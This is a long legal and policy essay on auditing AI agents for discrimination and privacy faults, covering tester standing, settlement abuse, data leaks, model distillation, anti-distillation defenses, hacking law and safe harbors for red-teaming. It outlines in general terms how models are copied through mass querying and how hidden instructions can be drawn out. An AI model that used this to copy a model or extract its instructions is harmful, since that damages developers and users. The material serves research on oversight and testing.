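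FBT Gibbons' *“Tester” Beware* recounts three rulings by Judge Gary Klausner against Rodriguez. In January 2025 he dismissed her wiretapping claim because she had not said what she searched for, so he could not tell whether it was sensitive. She added that information, but in March he dismissed the claim for good. He reasoned that she had visited the site fully expecting it to violate her privacy, so she had no reasonable expectation of privacy and had lost nothing. In April he gave the same reason for dismissing her other claim, about "pen registers", which record a communication's origin and destination but not its content. Verdin (2025) notes in *Tester Plaintiff Who Actively Seeks Out Privacy Violations Lacks Standing* that Rodriguez said she had also wanted to use the site as an ordinary customer. The judge considered that irrelevant because she had still expected the tracking.

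This reasoning doesn't have to apply to a tester who receives false information. As the judge read it, the law Rodriguez relied on protects a reasonable expectation of privacy, so what she expected was part of her claim. The Fair Housing Act protects people from discriminatory lies, and a lie is still false if the listener expected it. Maatman, Zmick and Schaller report in *California Court Sua Sponte Dismisses CIPA Class Action For Lack Of Standing* that the judge himself distinguished disability and free speech cases because the plaintiffs in them were injured whatever they had expected.

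The ruling is open to question even for privacy. Suppose a tenant who suspects her landlord of opening her mail sends herself a marked letter to prove it. Most people would say that he invades her privacy by opening it, even though she expected him to. If a privacy claim depends on what a person predicts rather than what she is entitled to, a company could weaken its customers' rights by becoming notorious for ignoring them.

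Other judges need not follow Judge Klausner. Mealey's *Privacy Tester's Data-Sharing Suit Partially Dismissed By California Federal Judge* (2026) reports that in May 2026 another federal judge in California let a self-described privacy tester pursue claims under the same state law and for intrusion. Burns (2026), in *Post-Popa v. Microsoft, Courts in California Keep the Standing Bar High*, explains that even ordinary users must now show the federal appeals court covering California more than a violation of the law when a website's tracking is routine and not sensitive. Someone who tests whether an AI agent secretly shares its chats should therefore expect more difficulty establishing standing than someone who tests whether it lies about apartments.

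### An AI agent on the other end

Suppose Keisha, a Black tester, asks an AI leasing assistant about a two-bedroom apartment and it tells her nothing is available. A minute later, it offers the same apartment to Emily, a white tester. If the assistant gave Keisha a false answer because of her race, her case closely resembles Coleman's. The Act forbids the false statement, and it would be strange if a landlord could escape liability by having software make it. Emily could not sue over the answer she got, because it was true.

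Keisha's claim depends on the comparison with Emily, because AI agents can also give false information by mistake. If the assistant wrongly tells everyone that the building is full, it has not misinformed anyone because of race. One such comparison may be enough to begin a lawsuit, since judges generally accept a plaintiff's factual claims at that stage, but it will rarely be enough to win, because the difference could be due to chance.

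A second kind of result is unequal treatment without any false statement, as when the assistant offers Emily a viewing but sends Keisha only a link to the rental criteria. Keisha was told nothing false, so the right recognized in *Havens* does not clearly help her. Other parts of the Act forbid discrimination in the terms and services of a rental, and she could argue that worse treatment because of her race is itself an injury. Her argument is better than Laufer's, because Laufer saw the same page as everyone else. The landlord would answer that Keisha lost nothing by missing a viewing she did not want, and since *TransUnion* some judges may agree.

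Much testing of AI agents removes the human testers altogether. A researcher runs a script that sends one message signed Keisha and another signed Emily. Neither person exists, and a script can't sue. The researcher or the nonprofit behind it would have to claim the injury, and several problems arise:

- The researcher may be white. That may matter less than it seems, because Willis lost his claim for having heard the truth and not for being white. The Act protects "any person" from a false statement made because of race, and it doesn't say that the race must be the listener's own. A landlord would reply that nobody discriminated against the researcher.
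- The researcher receives both answers. Coleman heard only the lie, but someone who has just read the true answer in another window will struggle to claim that the assistant withheld the truth. Having a different person run each half of the pair would reduce this problem.
- Perhaps nobody reads the replies until a program has counted them. A court might compare an unread lie to the false labels that stayed in TransUnion's files.

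A nonprofit could try to claim the false answers as its own injury, because the Act's definition of a person includes organizations. The Detroit group made a related argument about false information, but the Sixth Circuit did not decide it. The nonprofit's position would be stronger if its counselors used the assistant to find homes for clients and lost time or placements because of the false answers. It would then resemble HOME, while a group that only runs audits resembles the medical associations.

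No appellate decision appears to resolve these questions for software testers. For now, a group that may want to sue should have real people repeat its most important tests by hand and reserve the script for measuring how often the fault occurs.

Outside housing, testers usually have less to rely on. Someone who finds that a shopping agent quotes higher prices to customers with Black-sounding names can't claim a right to truthful information like Coleman's. But a tester who buys the product at the higher price has lost money, which is one of the clearest injuries a court can recognize. The company could argue that she brought the loss on herself, but she would at least have made a real contract, unlike the testers in *BMC* and *Kyles*.

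Testers who want a court to order changes must also show that the company is likely to injure them again. A tester can say that she will return to check the agent, but a judge may think that she would be seeking out the injury. A renter who is still looking for a home does not have this problem.

### Getting a test before a judge by other routes

Standing limits who can sue in federal court, but a real customer can still use a tester's evidence, and one plaintiff with standing is often enough. Judge Ho suggested in the Azalea Garden case that the group could join with someone the complex had refused. The Fifth Circuit majority added that groups can help such people sue on their own, and that a group with members can sometimes sue on behalf of an injured member. Open Communities and Elizabeth Richardson, whose voucher the chatbot had refused, sued Harbor together, so the case did not depend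 on the group's standing alone.

State courts are another option, because the federal Constitution's limits on standing do not bind them and each state sets its own rules, some of them looser. In Ann Arbor, where a city ordinance forbids refusing housing vouchers, a property company told Megan Morse, a voucher holder, that it did not accept them. *2026 Summer Newsletter Delivered* (2026), from FHC, a Michigan fair housing center, reports that the center's tests confirmed the refusals and that the center supported a University of Michigan law clinic in suing the company in county court in 2023. Under a settlement that the court approved in April 2025, the company must accept vouchers, train its staff and update its rental materials.

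A defendant can sometimes move a state case to federal court, as Autotrader did with *Rodriguez v. Autotrader.com, Inc*. If the federal court then finds that it has no power to hear the case, federal law normally requires it to send the case back. A company that moves a case and then argues that the plaintiff has no standing may therefore have to return to state court, although Judge Klausner dismissed Rodriguez's claims instead of sending them back.

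Attorneys general don't have to show that anyone lied to them, because enforcing the law is their job. The Justice Department sues using evidence from its own testers, and New Mexico used decoy accounts in its case against Meta. A nonprofit can give its test results to one of these offices, but the government then decides whether to sue, and it may have other priorities or dislike that kind of claim.

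Real users can also complain to a state civil rights agency, and this may be much faster than suing. WinnResidential rejected Mikhail Arroyo in April 2016. His mother complained to Connecticut's human rights commission, which held a hearing on June 13, 2017, and ten days later the company let him move in. The complaint may not have been the only reason, because Pennsylvania had withdrawn the shoplifting charge by April 2017. But when Arroyo and the Center sued CoreLogic in federal court in 2018, the case took almost eight years and they lost.

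## Extraction: testing for money, data or model copies

A tester who can sue can also offer not to, and many businesses will pay for that. Companies that complain of extraction often mean these payments. They also worry that a tester will leave with private information, or will collect enough of a model's answers to build a copy. Legitimate audits can bring in some of the same things. Open Communities won a settlement from Harbor, and everyone who tests a chatbot keeps its replies. What matters is how the tester's gain relates to the fault:

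| What the tester takes | When this is extraction | A question that helps to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The payment does nothing to get the fault fixed | Would the tester earn as much if the company left the fault in place? |
| Information about people or the business | The tester takes more than the finding requires | Could the tester prove the fault with less? |
| The model's abilities | The answers become training material for a rival system | Do the answers end up as measurements or as training data? |

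### Hundreds of lawsuits from one plaintiff

Deborah Laufer filed more than 600 federal lawsuits against hotels, according to *US Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Hotel ADA Case* by Jenner & Block, which represented the hotel in that case. The Supreme Court never decided whether she had standing. The hotel told the Court that a "cottage industry" of uninjured plaintiffs was using the threat of legal fees to extract settlements. A hotel that loses such a suit owes no damages but must fix its website and pay the plaintiff's lawyer.

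In 2023 a federal court in Maryland suspended one of Laufer's lawyers for lying in fee requests and settlement talks. The Supreme Court recounted in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* that the lawyer had demanded $10,000 per case while filing boilerplate complaints. This is good evidence that the lawyer was using the cases to extract money, but it doesn't show that the hotels' websites complied with the law.

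Tedisco (2025), in *Standing at the Crossroads*, reports that plaintiffs filed 2,722 federal suits under this part of the law in 2013, 11,452 in 2021 and 8,694 in 2022. About 37% of the 2022 suits concerned websites. The totals also include suits by ordinary customers over problems such as missing ramps, so we can't tell from them how much of the growth was abuse. Some of the filing does look mechanical. One blind tester sued ten New York art galleries whose names began with A, then continued through the alphabet to H, and another tester took the rest.

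### Why fixed damages invite volume

Fixed damages make this kind of filing more profitable. Barnes & Thornburg's *CIPA/ECPA Website-Tracking Privacy Litigation in 2026* (2026), written for businesses, describes a wave of claims under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, the law behind the Autotrader case. A successful plaintiff gets $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater. Many claims concern website chat tools, usually on the theory that the outside firm supplying the tool intercepts what visitors type. A plaintiff can allege that the site had such a tool, that they visited it, and that information went to another company. A script can look for those facts on thousands of websites.

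Suppose that checking one website costs *c* and that the script finds an apparent violation on a share *v* of them. A demand letter costs *d*, and a company that receives one pays an amount *S* with probability *q*. The average gain per website checked is

gain = *v*(*qS* − *d*) − *c*

If a check costs 10 cents, a fifth of sites show an apparent violation, a letter costs $100, and one company in ten pays $2,000, the gain is

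0.20 × (0.10 × $2,000 − $100) − $0.10 = $19.90

Checking 10,000 sites would bring in about $199,000. The formula doesn't measure harm to visitors. The claims don't have to be right either, because a company that expects to spend $30,000 defending itself will save money by settling for $2,000, even if it is almost certain to win.

A class action increases the amount at stake further, because 2,000 visitors at $5,000 each come to $10 million. Leasing assistants are exposed to such claims because a software firm often runs them for the landlord. Unlike a website scan, a test of a leasing assistant might need 680 conversations in each group to measure a small difference in service. If a court treated every conversation as a separate violation, one group's 680 would be worth $3.4 million, even though the tester had held them for statistical reasons.

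The law is less favorable to plaintiffs than this arithmetic suggests. Barnes & Thornburg report that judges disagree about how far California's law applies to ordinary website tools, and that a visitor's consent is still the most important defense. But by late 2025 the number of suits had risen sharply, and efforts to change the law had stalled.

### The case for the serial plaintiff

The best defense of people like Laufer is that hardly anyone else would enforce the rule. Tedisco points out that a disabled traveler who can't find out whether a hotel has a suitable room has little reason to sue, because there are no damages to win and a court order would come too late for the trip. The Justice Department could bring the case but has other work. Bayefsky (2024), in *Public-Law Litigation at a Crossroads*, likewise argues that federal courts should accept tester suits as an appropriate way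 to enforce the law.

A tester can also be motivated by both money and principle. Albert Dytch, who has muscular dystrophy, has filed more than 180 disability suits in California, where state law allows plaintiffs to recover damages. He told *The New York Times Magazine*, "If there weren't some money involved, I probably wouldn't do it," but said his main aim was better access. It would be odd to demand purer motives of him than of a lawyer or a building inspector, who also expect to be paid.

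Tedisco also quotes a disabled lawyer, Amy Vandeveld, who asks what difference it makes whether one person files 300 lawsuits or 300 people file one each. It makes none to a customer in a wheelchair who can't get through the door. But the claims may differ in quality, because 300 customers would each have met a barrier that mattered to them, while someone working from a template may not have checked for one. Customers also gain nothing if the suits end in private payments and the doors stay too narrow.

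Tedisco says that testers who exploit the system are the exception, but supports this with interviews, not a count. The claim that most federal cases target large businesses rests on a 2009 article, which predates most of the growth in lawsuits. The defense of testers does establish that a violation is real no matter who finds it. That is a good reason to make the business fix the violation, but it doesn't settle how much the finder should be paid.

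### Paying for correction

One remedy is to make the tester give notice and allow the business time for repairs before suing. This works well for a missing paragraph on a hotel's website, which may cost less to add than hiring a lawyer to answer a letter. But if businesses can't be sued until they have been warned, they can ignore the law until somebody writes. Notice is also a poor remedy for past discrimination, such as when a leasing assistant has spent a year telling Black renters that nothing is available and some of them have lost homes as a result.

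Legislators could instead cap the damages. With a cap of $500 in the example above, the claimant would lose about $10 on every website checked and would stop, but so would an honest tester with the same costs. A better cap would apply per fault, not per conversation, so that a careful tester could repeat a question without multiplying the damages owed.

Tying payment to correction separates good claims from bad ones more effectively. If companies pay only after an independent check confirms both the fault and its repair, a careless claimant whose accusations are wrong half the time collects half as often, and a gain of $19.90 per site becomes a loss of 10 cents. A tester whose accusations are all correct still earns $19.90, if companies remain as willing to pay. The law would need a deadline after which the company owes the money even if it hasn't fixed the fault. Otherwise, a company could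 avoid paying by never fixing anything.

For an AI agent, the check should use several hundred new questions, because a company can easily fix the answer to the one question in the complaint. Tenant Turner's settlement came fairly close to this arrangement, since the company had removed the voucher restrictions before it agreed to pay the three fair housing groups.

Private settlements make this hard to monitor. Tedisco lists court approval of settlements as one possible reform. A judge could then see whether the business had paid for a repair or had only paid the plaintiff to drop the case.

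Even a bug bounty, a reward that a company chooses to offer for reports of security flaws, doesn't prove that the person who collects it acted in good faith. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies. The criminal had broken into and extorted both.

### When an agent reveals other people's data

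Suppose a tester asks a leasing assistant about a two-bedroom apartment, and the reply includes another applicant's name, phone number and income. That reply is enough to prove the leak. A tester who keeps asking until they have collected 5,000 records has a more dramatic finding, but has also exposed 5,000 people and may have done more harm than the leak had before the test.

Testers can often avoid using strangers' data. Two colleagues can open accounts, enter invented details in one, and try to retrieve them from the other. If that works, the assistant doesn't keep customers' data separate. The test won't show how many real records are at risk, but the company can find that out from its own system.

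If real data does appear, the tester should stop, tell the company quickly and hide the personal details in any working copy. Whether to delete the original is harder to decide, because keeping it puts the applicant at risk, but deleting it lets the company deny that the leak happened. A sensible compromise is to leave one encrypted copy with a lawyer or regulator until the company confirms the fault, then delete it.

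Rules in other fields differ on whether researchers can keep their evidence. *PETLP* (2025), a guide to using social media data in research, quotes an EU copyright rule that lets researchers keep secure copies so that others can verify their results, though it doesn't give anyone permission to keep a stranger's income details. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that researchers who use a social media company's official data connection typically have to delete whatever the company has removed. An AI company that imposed this second rule on testers could get rid of their evidence by deleting the conversation.

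Anthropic has shown that an investigator can report a leak without repeating the leaked data. It found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had forwarded its customers' requests to Anthropic's Claude, apparently without telling the customers. The requests contained working passwords and surveillance footage of a person a user was tracking. Anthropic described the kinds of data and the customers' lines of work but did not print the passwords or name the person in the footage.

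An agent may also reveal its hidden instructions, the text that directs its behavior. These usually contain no one's private information, but a company may have spent months writing them. They can also be the best evidence available. An instruction to a leasing assistant to turn away voucher holders would show that somebody had chosen the policy, and might help establish whether that was the landlord or the software firm.

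But language models sometimes make things up, including their own instructions. Before relying on such a line, the tester should check whether new accounts get the same text and, more importantly, whether the assistant actually turns voucher holders away. The tester can then publish the lines relevant to the fault and keep the rest for a court or regulator. Selling the whole text to a rival software firm would be extraction, even if the test began for good reasons.

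### How to copy a model by asking it questions

The third kind of extraction, copying the model's abilities, relies on distillation, or training one model on another's answers. A developer sends a large set of prompts to a strong "teacher" model, saves the replies, and adjusts a "student" model to make it more likely to produce the words the teacher wrote. The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the answer. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill somebody else's model without permission.

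In a February 2026 memo to a US House of Representatives committee, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work (Taipei Times 2026, carrying a Bloomberg story). According to The News, OpenAI said in the memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI's complaint could be correct even though OpenAI was then defending itself against a charge of copying by the *New York Times*.

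Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. By September, Anthropic had raised its count to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

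Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the episodes to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in how people see them. But three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*.

### Signs that separate an auditor from a copier

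Volume is the obvious sign, but it works in only one direction:

| Activity | Requests |
|---|---|
| Harvey and colleagues' audit of Amazon's shopping assistant | 720 |
| Xiaomi's copying of Claude over 20 days, as Anthropic counts it | more than 400,000 |
| Alibaba's copying of Claude from May to July 2026, as Anthropic counts it | more than 151 million |
| News publishers' attempts to make OpenAI's models reproduce articles, as OpenAI counts them | more than 250 million |

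A few hundred questions about jackets or apartments would be almost useless to someone building a general-purpose model, so it is easy to rule out copying as the purpose of a small audit. A large number of requests is much weaker evidence that the sender is copying a model, since the publishers sent more requests than Alibaba did and were collecting evidence for a lawsuit.

False accounts don't settle the matter either, since Morosini and colleagues used them to audit X.

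The content of the requests is more informative, but still ambiguous. The signs of copying that Anthropic lists are heavy volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts and a focus on abilities worth training. But a matched-pair test is also repetitive by design and concentrates on one narrow subject. The subject itself is the better clue, because copiers mostly want coding, reasoning and using software tools, while someone testing for housing discrimination asks about apartments.

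This clue fails when a safety researcher studies the same abilities that a copier wants. Anthropic describes one lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. A red team might have sent the same requests. The lab's purpose became clear afterwards, when it used the successful methods to collect reasoning on a larger scale.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) explains why a company can't solve this just by watching requests more closely. Ordinary users also run test scripts, paste templates and ask about the same news, so a copying campaign stands out only if it looks more unusual than the most unusual group of ordinary users that week. Some copiers send real customers' requests, as Moonshot did when it relayed almost 300,000 of them in ten days. Such requests may be statistically identical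 to normal traffic, and if they are, no monitor that sees only the requests can distinguish them.

How testers use the answers is therefore better evidence of whether they are auditing a model or copying it than the answers themselves. An auditor normally publishes a method and a result, which a copier has no reason to do. However, publishing every transcript of a very large audit could give anyone the data to train a copy. In that case, the tester can publish the prompts, the scores and a random sample of conversations, and let other researchers check the rest under supervision.

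A tester can also show good faith by promising in writing not to train a competing model on the answers, and by leaving the full set with an independent party. This is more useful than deleting the answers afterwards, because nobody outside can confirm the deletion, and it destroys evidence that the company may later dispute. The promise should cover only competing models, since a tester may want to train a small program to score how helpful each reply was, which wouldn't compete with a leasing assistant.

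### Defenses that can distort an audit

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a drop of about 90% to 99% in the data that copiers harvest. Several of the defenses could also stop auditors, but the figure does not measure that effect.

The first group of defenses keeps suspicious users out. The US agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed, which is what a tester on a deadline might do. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programs because copiers had exploited both. Genuine researchers can pass an identity check, but then the company knows who is testing it. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes how rate limits and bot-detection software also obstruct independent tests of health chatbots.

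Long tests risk being mistaken for attempts to copy a model. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a trap for copiers, warns that measuring false alarms per query may understate the risk to legitimate heavy users. Its simulated innocent sessions are 50 queries long. One part of the suspicion score grows with session length and reaches at most 0.07 after 50 queries. By the same formula, it could reach 0.7 after 500 queries, which is a small number for an audit.

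Contracts can have a similar effect. *Silent Updates* (2026) finds that six of nine AI providers restrict benchmarking. In most cases, the restriction is a clause against building competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking.

The second group of defenses lets the user in but changes the answers. This is worse for an audit than blocking, because a blocked tester knows that the test has failed. The agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers, so a tester mistaken for one may report a fault that no customer would see. In a matched-pair test, altered responses could create a false gap or hide a real one.

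Some of these changes are hard to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes an existing defense that can leave the final answer correct while spoiling the reasoning before it, for example by switching to another language. A tester who checks only final answers would miss this, and one who reads the reasoning to learn why an agent rejected someone could be badly misled. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) aims to make such changes harder to detect. It also warns that summaries of the reasoning, which are more commonly shown to users as a precaution, can leave out important steps or add invented ones.

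Ordinary-request tests of a leasing assistant should suffer least, because they rarely need the model's reasoning and they reach the model through the landlord's website. The model's developer may therefore see only the software firm's account, with the tester's questions mixed with those of real renters. Researchers who test the model directly don't have this protection.

Companies could reduce the damage by blocking suspected copiers openly and altering answers only when they have strong evidence. They should also record which answers they altered, so that when a tester reports a fault, they can check whether their own defenses caused it.

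## Permission: terms of service, hacking law and safe harbors

A company that closes a tester's account can often cite a rule the tester accepted when opening the account. Someone who walks into a rental office has accepted no such rule, because the landlord has invited the public in and visitors sign nothing before asking about an apartment. Most landlords would turn away a visitor they knew to be a tester, but that doesn't make the visitor a trespasser. In *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1995), eye doctors sued a television network for sending people with hidden cameras to pose as patients. The federal appeals court in Chicago compared these people to housing testers and found no trespass, because they had entered only areas open to any patient and had not disrupted the clinic's work.

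Opening an account online usually means agreeing to terms of service, a contract the company writes. *Testing the Limits of the First Amendment* notes, for example, that the property site Zillow banned automated queries and the job site Monster.com banned false biographical information. A paired test with invented applicants breaks Monster.com's rule, and running it by script breaks Zillow's.

AI developers also restrict attempts to make their systems misbehave. In 2025, OpenAI's terms prohibited users from bypassing its safety measures or using programs to extract answers. Anthropic barred most automated use of its chat service and any jailbreaking it had not approved in advance. Google prohibited users from bypassing its safety filters but said it might make exceptions for scientific work. A red-teamer may break several of these rules, though none of them prohibits typing an ordinary question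 about apartments.

### When breaking the rules counts as hacking

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It also lets companies sue, usually only if they have lost at least $5,000. In 2008 federal prosecutors used it against Lori Drew in a cyberbullying case, arguing that a fake profile on the social network MySpace broke the site's terms, which required truthful information. A judge threw out the conviction, but other courts continued to treat some breaches of a website's terms as hacking. Under that reading, an online civil rights test that broke a site's terms could be a federal crime.

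Christian Sandvig, who had proposed the five designs for algorithm audits, and other researchers challenged the Act in 2016. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to put fictitious job seekers and openings on hiring sites to test whether the sites ranked candidates differently by race or sex. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington held that breaking a public website's terms in this way would not violate the Act, reasoning that otherwise each website could decide what counts as a crime.

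The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly too, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. His department's policy forbade this, but his job entitled him to use the database. The Court overturned his conviction, holding that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. By that reasoning, a tester who questions a chatbot that is open to anyone doesn't violate the Act by having a secret purpose. But the Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can put something off limits, or whether a contract can too.

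In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers. The policy also says that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites would not alone justify charges, which comes very close to describing a paired test. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration can change it.

The legal risk rises when a company sends a tester a letter demanding that the testing stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a case in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court held that a firm broke the Act by continuing to use Facebook after such a letter, even though users had shared their passwords with it. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the same court thought a firm probably did not break the Act by collecting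 public profiles after a similar letter, because anyone could see those pages without a password. Testing a leasing assistant that chats with every visitor to a website looks more like *hiQ*, while testing an agent that works only inside a customer's account looks more like *Power Ventures*.

A dispute over AI shopping complicates the law for testers who use software. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops on Amazon for its user, and in March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order in August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the judges regarded the assistant as a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's theory could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. The court left its decision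 in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

This protects the maker of a testing tool better than it protects the tester. A nonprofit that sends an AI shopper to a store is the user, so it may be the one that "accesses" the store's computers. The judges noted that Amazon could still control its users through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against those users, which the ruling doesn't settle.

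### Contracts and account bans

A company that can't show a test violated hacking law may still have a claim for breach of contract. LinkedIn won such a claim against hiQ, which sold analyses of other companies' workforces. In 2022 a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data automatically and by having contractors use false profiles. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

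To win such a case, the company must first show that the tester agreed to its terms. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* reports that the lending site LendingTree could not hold customers to an arbitration clause because its web design had prevented "mutual assent". A company whose pop-up leasing chatbot puts its terms behind a small link may have the same problem. A tester who ticked "I agree" to open an account will find it much harder to deny agreeing to the terms.

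The company must usually also show that the breach caused it damage. When X, the social network, sued the data firm Bright Data, a federal judge dismissed the contract claim over access to X's systems because X had not alleged any resulting damage, as *Elon Musk's Gifts to Web Scrapers* recounts. A small test of a leasing assistant may cause the landlord too little damage to support such a claim. Limiting the burden on the business is therefore legally safer for testers as well as more ethical.

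For a small, careful test, the bigger danger is therefore an account ban, which the company can impose immediately without proving anything to a judge. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied protected works, and gave no warning or explanation. It also gave no refunds, so the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

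Longpre and colleagues report that fear of suspension leads researchers to delay projects or choose less sensitive subjects. This is plausible, but they base it on informal conversations among people who do this research and may share a grievance against the companies. The sample also leaves out anyone the rules had already scared off, so it can't show how much testing the bans prevent.

### Is a test protected speech?

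*Testing the Limits of the First Amendment* argues that the Constitution should protect online testers from the hacking law. The First Amendment protects some false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Testers in a paired test lie to find out whether a company obeys civil rights law, as an undercover reporter might, and courts have valued such evidence for decades. A law that punishes the lie therefore suppresses information that the public has a strong interest in hearing. The article recommends constitutional protection over amending the hacking law because a later Congress could undo the change.

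The argument is persuasive against a prosecutor but much less so against a company. The First Amendment restrains the government, not a landlord who closes a tester's account. According to the article, a court's enforcement of a private claim can sometimes count as government action, but the Supreme Court has become less willing to treat it that way. Companies can also cite *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect a newspaper from being sued for breaking its promise to keep a source's name secret. A company could argue that a tester who agreed to its terms also made a promise. Judge Bates didn't need to decide the speech argument in *Sandvig v. Barr* because he held that the planned research was legal.

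Free speech matters more when a company seeks damages for the effects of a critical report. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the nonprofit whose researchers posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, had earlier criticized X for hosting hateful posts. Its criticism relied partly on posts it had collected automatically. According to the judge's order, published by FindLaw, the group had accepted X's terms when it opened an account in 2019, and those terms banned automated collection without consent. X sued in July 2023, blaming the group for driving away advertisers.

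In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's suit against CCDH, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). The Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil liberties groups had argued to the court that companies should not use contract claims to recover for damage to their reputation (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*). X replied on appeal that it had brought a "vanilla" contract claim for economic loss and had never alleged defamation (MLex, *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case*, 2024).

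X is right that a promise not to collect data can be binding. But any advertisers who left did so because of what the group published. If X could recover lost advertising revenue under its contract, it could make a critic pay for a true report, which defamation law would not allow. A claim for the cost of the automated collection would not raise this problem. The judges who heard the appeal appeared skeptical of X's case, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, but they had not ruled by the start of October 2026, when the group had been defending itself for more than three years.

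X's claim against Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, resembles the entrapment objection. In November 2023 Media Matters published screenshots of big companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued in Texas, alleging that the group had used an account that followed only extremists and large advertisers, then refreshed the page until such pairings appeared. A judge allowed the case to proceed in August 2024. X also sued for defamation in Ireland. A California judge ordered X to stop pursuing that case, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). Disclosing the number of attempts and the account's settings would weaken a claim like X's, but a company could still sue.

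### Promises to leave testers alone

Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to remove much of this risk voluntarily by offering two safe harbors. The legal one is a promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and the technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Companies already made narrower promises to people who look for security flaws. In the 2024 policies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed, these promises mostly excluded research on problems such as hate speech, and Meta and Anthropic kept the final say over who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its own promise to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

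HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs for other businesses, launched a standard promise for AI in January 2026. Any of its customers can adopt it. The text in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers much of the same ground as the earlier proposal:

| | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | HackerOne's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The company won't sue researchers who follow its rules | The company won't sue over good-faith research |
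| Terms of service | The company waives terms that would forbid the research | The same, "on a limited basis" |
| Account bans | The company tries to avoid them, hears appeals and restores accounts | No specific promise |
| Researcher's duties | Report flaws promptly, keep details private for an agreed time (usually 90 days), avoid harming users and delete any private data | Report the research to the company, avoid harm and use the results mainly for safety or security |
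| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Not specified |

The most serious gap in HackerOne's version is that it doesn't promise not to ban testers. A tester whose account is banned can't finish the test, even if they are protected from lawsuits. The exemption from the terms of service might be enough to prevent a ban, but a clear promise with a right of appeal would be much safer.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell researchers from people who merely claim to be researchers. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or companies could review suspensions afterwards through an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. Advance approval suits someone who needs to send thousands of alarming prompts, but it works badly for a paired tester if the company can see which accounts belong to approved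 researchers, because it could then give those accounts better service.

Both versions also fit security flaws better than discrimination. If a leasing assistant leaks tenants' bank details, 90 days of silence gives the company time to fix the leak before thieves learn of it. Silence has no such benefit when the assistant turns away Black renters, who go on losing apartments without knowing why. Early notice also lets the company change the assistant before testers have collected enough conversations to prove a pattern. A safe harbor for civil rights tests should therefore let testers finish the test, and tell a regulator or a court, before they tell the company.

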